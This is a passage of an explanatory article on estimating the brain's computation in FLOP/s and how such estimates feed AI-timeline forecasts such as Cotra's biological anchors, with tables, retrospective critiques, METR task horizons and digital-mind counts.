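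Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of FLOPs per synaptic event. Perfect measurements of synapse counts and firing rates would still leave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

The example leaves out the neurons' firing decisions. Running Izhikevich's simple model for every neuron would add 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which would raise the median to 2.3 × 10^15 and the bottom of the range to about 1.4 × 10^15. The top would hardly change because it is already much larger than the amount added.

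A larger problem is that the whole formula might be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that modeling each neuron requires something like Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network, for a total of about 10^21 FLOP/s.

| | Three inputs only | With a 10% chance of 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a lower value | 6 × 10^13 | 6.5 × 10^13 |
| Median | 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Mean | 4.3 × 10^15 | 10^20 |
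| 5% chance of a higher value | 1.7 × 10^16 | 10^21 |

The mean increases by a factor of about 23,000 while the median barely changes. The "expected FLOP/s of the brain" therefore mostly reflects how much probability was given to the most extreme case. The median is more useful for forecasting dates because computing power grows exponentially, so each factor of ten takes about the same time. The mean is relevant to someone who has to pay for the computing, however much is needed.

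### Errors that move together

The three errors are probably not independent. The brain's energy supply is limited, so more synapses would mean lower firing rates, which narrows the range slightly. Other errors are likely to be in the same direction as each other. Someone who assumes that simple models are adequate will choose low figures for transmission, learning and dendrites, and if that assumption is wrong, all three will be too low.

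If each pair of errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the 90% range would widen to between 2 × 10^13 and 4.5 × 10^16. With perfect correlation it would return to 10^13 to 10^17.

Combining different methods raises a similar problem. Scaling up from neural networks fitted to retinal cells gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, far above the example's median. One could treat the two results as noisy measurements of the same quantity and average them on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to the narrower one. The combined median would be 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, with a range of 6 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^16. This range is narrower than either of the two it combines, even though the two results differ by a factor of 1,000.

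Giving each method a probability of being right is better than averaging the estimates. With a 90% weight on the synapse-based estimate and 10% on the retina networks, the median is 1.3 × 10^15 and the range is 6.5 × 10^13 to 10^18. The retina networks may be larger than they need to be, in which case averaging them in would raise the estimate for no good reason. But if the estimate based on them is right, the brain's capacity could be very high, and weighting by probability keeps that possibility.

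The expert opinion Carlsmith gathered may also be biased. He found experts partly through recommendations and connections with his professional circle, rather than trying to interview a representative sample, and he suspects that this favoured those sympathetic to low estimates. He lists a more representative survey as a useful next project.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Besides his two headline judgements, Carlsmith gives a full set of probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed to run one type of model well enough to perform the brain's tasks, on a computer that can skip multiplications by zero. This type of model has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, and each plays roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

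| FLOP/s needed | Probability | What could put the requirement there |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | Average firing rates under 0.1 Hz, or less than one FLOP per event, with everything else also cheap |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | About one FLOP per event and simple neurons, with little extra for dendrites or learning |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | Up to 100 times as much, to cover learning and more detailed neurons |
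| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | Neurons as complex as large artificial networks, or synapses that need an update at every time-step |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | A basic mistake in current thinking, or biology that is very hard to reproduce with arithmetic |

He puts his median at around 10^15. Spreading the probability evenly within each row gives 2 × 10^15, which is the same to the nearest order of magnitude.

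The table gives a 45% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, but his headline judgement is that it is more likely than not to be enough. The two are compatible because the headline judgement allows any program, and he thinks modelling every neuron and synapse may well be overkill.

His distribution is far wider than the worked example's. He puts 25% above 10^17 and 15% below 10^13, while the example puts 0.4% in each of those ranges. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about the formula, including errors nobody has thought of yet. He says wide margins seem right when so little is settled, and that his numbers were still changing in the last stages of the project.

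That seems the better practice, though the exact percentages are not very reliable. If a reader corrects for the choice of experts by moving ten percentage points from the 10^13 to 10^15 row to the 10^17 to 10^21 row, the median rises from 2 × 10^15 to 10^16.

### From running a brain to training a model

The early forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil relied only on estimates of the computing power needed to run a system equivalent to the brain. In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. He was about right, since a V100 chip with that speed cost about $10,000 in 2020. But nobody had software that could make the chip do everything a person does.

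Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the estimate of the brain's computational capacity to work out the cost of producing the software. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her framework treats computing power as the main bottleneck. She estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system, then when somebody could afford it.

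The simplest comparison is with a human life. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 such lifetimes. GPT-4 could not do most of what an adult can, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the training methods of 2023.

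This is weak evidence about whether 10^15 FLOP/s is the right estimate for running a brain, because artificial networks learn much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates with roughly 100 lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as an intuitive grasp of faces or physics.

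Cotra therefore raised the lifetime figure by a factor of about 1,000, which she calls somewhat arbitrary, but still gave it a weight of only 5%. She argued that if the figure were right, companies that could easily afford the training would probably have built such a system already.

She put most weight on a different calculation, in which she assumed that the system would run on about 10^16 FLOP/s. She chose ten times her central figure for the brain because human designs in other fields tend to be less efficient than natural ones. A typical neural network using that much computation would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and larger networks need more training examples.

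The cost also depends on how much experience each example involves, which Cotra calls the effective horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second of reading. A model that learns to run long projects might need months of experience to find out whether a change helped. With one example per parameter, a simplification of her formula, a one-second horizon gives

10^16 FLOP/s × 1 second × 3 × 10^14 examples = 3 × 10^30 FLOP

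and a one-year horizon gives about 10^38. These are close to the ends of her own range of medians, 10^31 and 10^38.

The table applies the same simplification to the genome row. That row assumes the system has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8, and needs about five years of experience per example. The evolution row multiplies the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 FLOP/s, the combined figure for all the animals alive at one time, most of which are tiny worms.

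| Basis | Training FLOP | Cotra's weight | Effect of a tenfold higher figure for the human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, raised 1,000 times | 10^27 | 5% | 10 times |
| Neural network, one-second horizon | 3 × 10^30 | 20% | About 100 times |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 10 times |
| Neural network, one-day horizon | 3 × 10^35 | 30% | About 100 times |
| Neural network, one-year horizon | 10^38 | 15% | About 100 times |
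| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | None directly |
| More than any of these | | 10% | |

The brain estimate affects the neural network rows in two ways. A higher estimate means that each second of training takes more computation, and that the network has more parameters and so needs more examples. An error of one order of magnitude in the brain estimate therefore becomes an error of about two orders of magnitude in the training estimate.

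Developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, but their hardware indicates what is possible. If Colossus 2 ran at a third of its 8-bit peak for 100 days, it would do about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 8,000 lifetimes. Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020. If better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, six years of progress would make this run equivalent to about 6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020. That exceeds the median for the lifetime row and is about equal to the median for the one-second neural network, but it is far below the medians for the other rows.

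### How far the brain figure moves the date

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of ten takes

log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.4 years

The worked example's 90% range extends 1.22 orders of magnitude on either side of 10^15. In the neural network rows, this margin doubles to 2.4 orders of magnitude of training compute, or about 3.5 years on either side of the central date.

The date is less sensitive to the brain estimate when compute grows fast:

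| Yearly growth in compute | Years for a factor of ten | Delay if the brain figure is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (spending is flat and prices halve every two years) | 6.6 | 13 years |
| 3.6 times | 1.8 | 3.6 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 2.9 years |
| 10.7 times (including better algorithms) | 1.0 | 1.9 years |

An error in the estimate of the brain's computational capacity matters little while spending on AI is rising quickly. It would matter much more if spending levelled off before anyone had reached the required amount of computation.

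Cotra's own forecast went wrong mainly because she underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms. Her median date was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by Scott Alexander (2026), draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the review put the actual rate at about 200%. Effective compute was growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, instead of the 3.6 that the model assumed.

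In a simplified forecast, training compute starts at the roughly 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3 in 2020 and has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude to reach 10^35. This takes about 22 years if compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and 12 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7, so the faster rate moves the arrival date from 2042 to 2032. Delaying arrival by ten years at the faster rate would require a brain estimate about 100,000 times higher.

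Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers couldn't measure their progress on it directly. Alexander's explanation is that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains.

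### Objections to brain-based forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He didn't trust the biological comparisons, and he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compared this to aviation, where nobody in 1900 could have built a 1920 airliner just by spending more. Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date was too late, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

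Alexander replies that no such change of method had happened by early 2026, and that progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. He agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. He also finds that the model's results barely change if he keeps only the most plausible comparison, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This is because the very high and very low comparisons cancel out, which he admits could be luck.

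With the corrected growth rates, Crox's version of the model gives 2030. Alexander finds this impressive because it matches current expectations, but agreement with other forecasts is weak support. Any estimate of the compute that transformative AI needs will remain untested until somebody builds it, and Yudkowsky's doubts about deriving that estimate from biology are still reasonable.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He mainly criticised the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, but also the algorithmic forecast, which proved to be the bigger problem. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related point that Cotra's range of dates was too narrow because she had used a distribution for the compute required but single values for some of the growth rates. The worked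 example would have the same fault if it fixed the FLOPs per event at 10.

Others think the brain figure is too low. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who in 2023 put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, expected human-level systems to need far more computation than Carlsmith's median. A higher requirement would raise the cost of running AI as well as training it. At 10^12 FLOPs per joule and five cents per kilowatt-hour, a system that needs 10^15 FLOP/s would draw one kilowatt and cost about five cents an hour in electricity. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it would draw 100 megawatts and cost $5,000 an hour, too much to replace most workers.

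Language models are evidence against such a high figure, at least for written work, because the model in the earlier example needed only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s to reason through hard problems.

There are also reasons to expect a lower requirement. Carlsmith points out that neurons are noisy and that many of them do similar things, so a program may not need to model each one. Brains also had to grow from a single cell, fit inside a skull and keep working at every stage, and evolution could never redesign them from scratch.

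### What forecasters use in 2026

Forecasters now rely less on estimates of how much computation a brain might need, because they can measure what AI systems do. The best-known measure is the task horizon, the length of task that a system completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026, METR estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

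Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires 3.4 doublings, which would take 10 months at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one. This calculation doesn't involve neurons, but the choice of target horizon is a weak point. Alexander reports that the forecasting group AI Futures guessed that systems would need horizons of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development, and he cautions that METR's measure may not translate directly into real work.

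Forecasters also look at how much AI speeds up programmers and at AI companies' revenue. Faster programming could speed up AI research, while revenue shows whether customers find the systems useful and helps pay for larger training runs. Neither measures how close a system is to matching a person at everything.

### Counting digital minds

The estimated number of digital minds is the available compute divided by the FLOP/s each one needs, so a higher estimate of the FLOP/s needed gives a lower number of minds.

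In Shiller's illustration, digital minds get 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 2050. Applying the worked example's distribution gives a median of 20 million minds and a 90% range of about 1 million to 340 million. The mean is higher, at 87 million, because the cases in which each mind needs very little compute produce very large numbers of minds.

Adding the 10% chance that each mind needs 10^21 FLOP/s, which would allow only 20 minds, lowers the mean number of minds to 78 million but multiplies the mean compute requirement by 23,000. Someone estimating how many digital minds there could be should therefore worry more about whether the brain needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s than about whether it needs 10^21.
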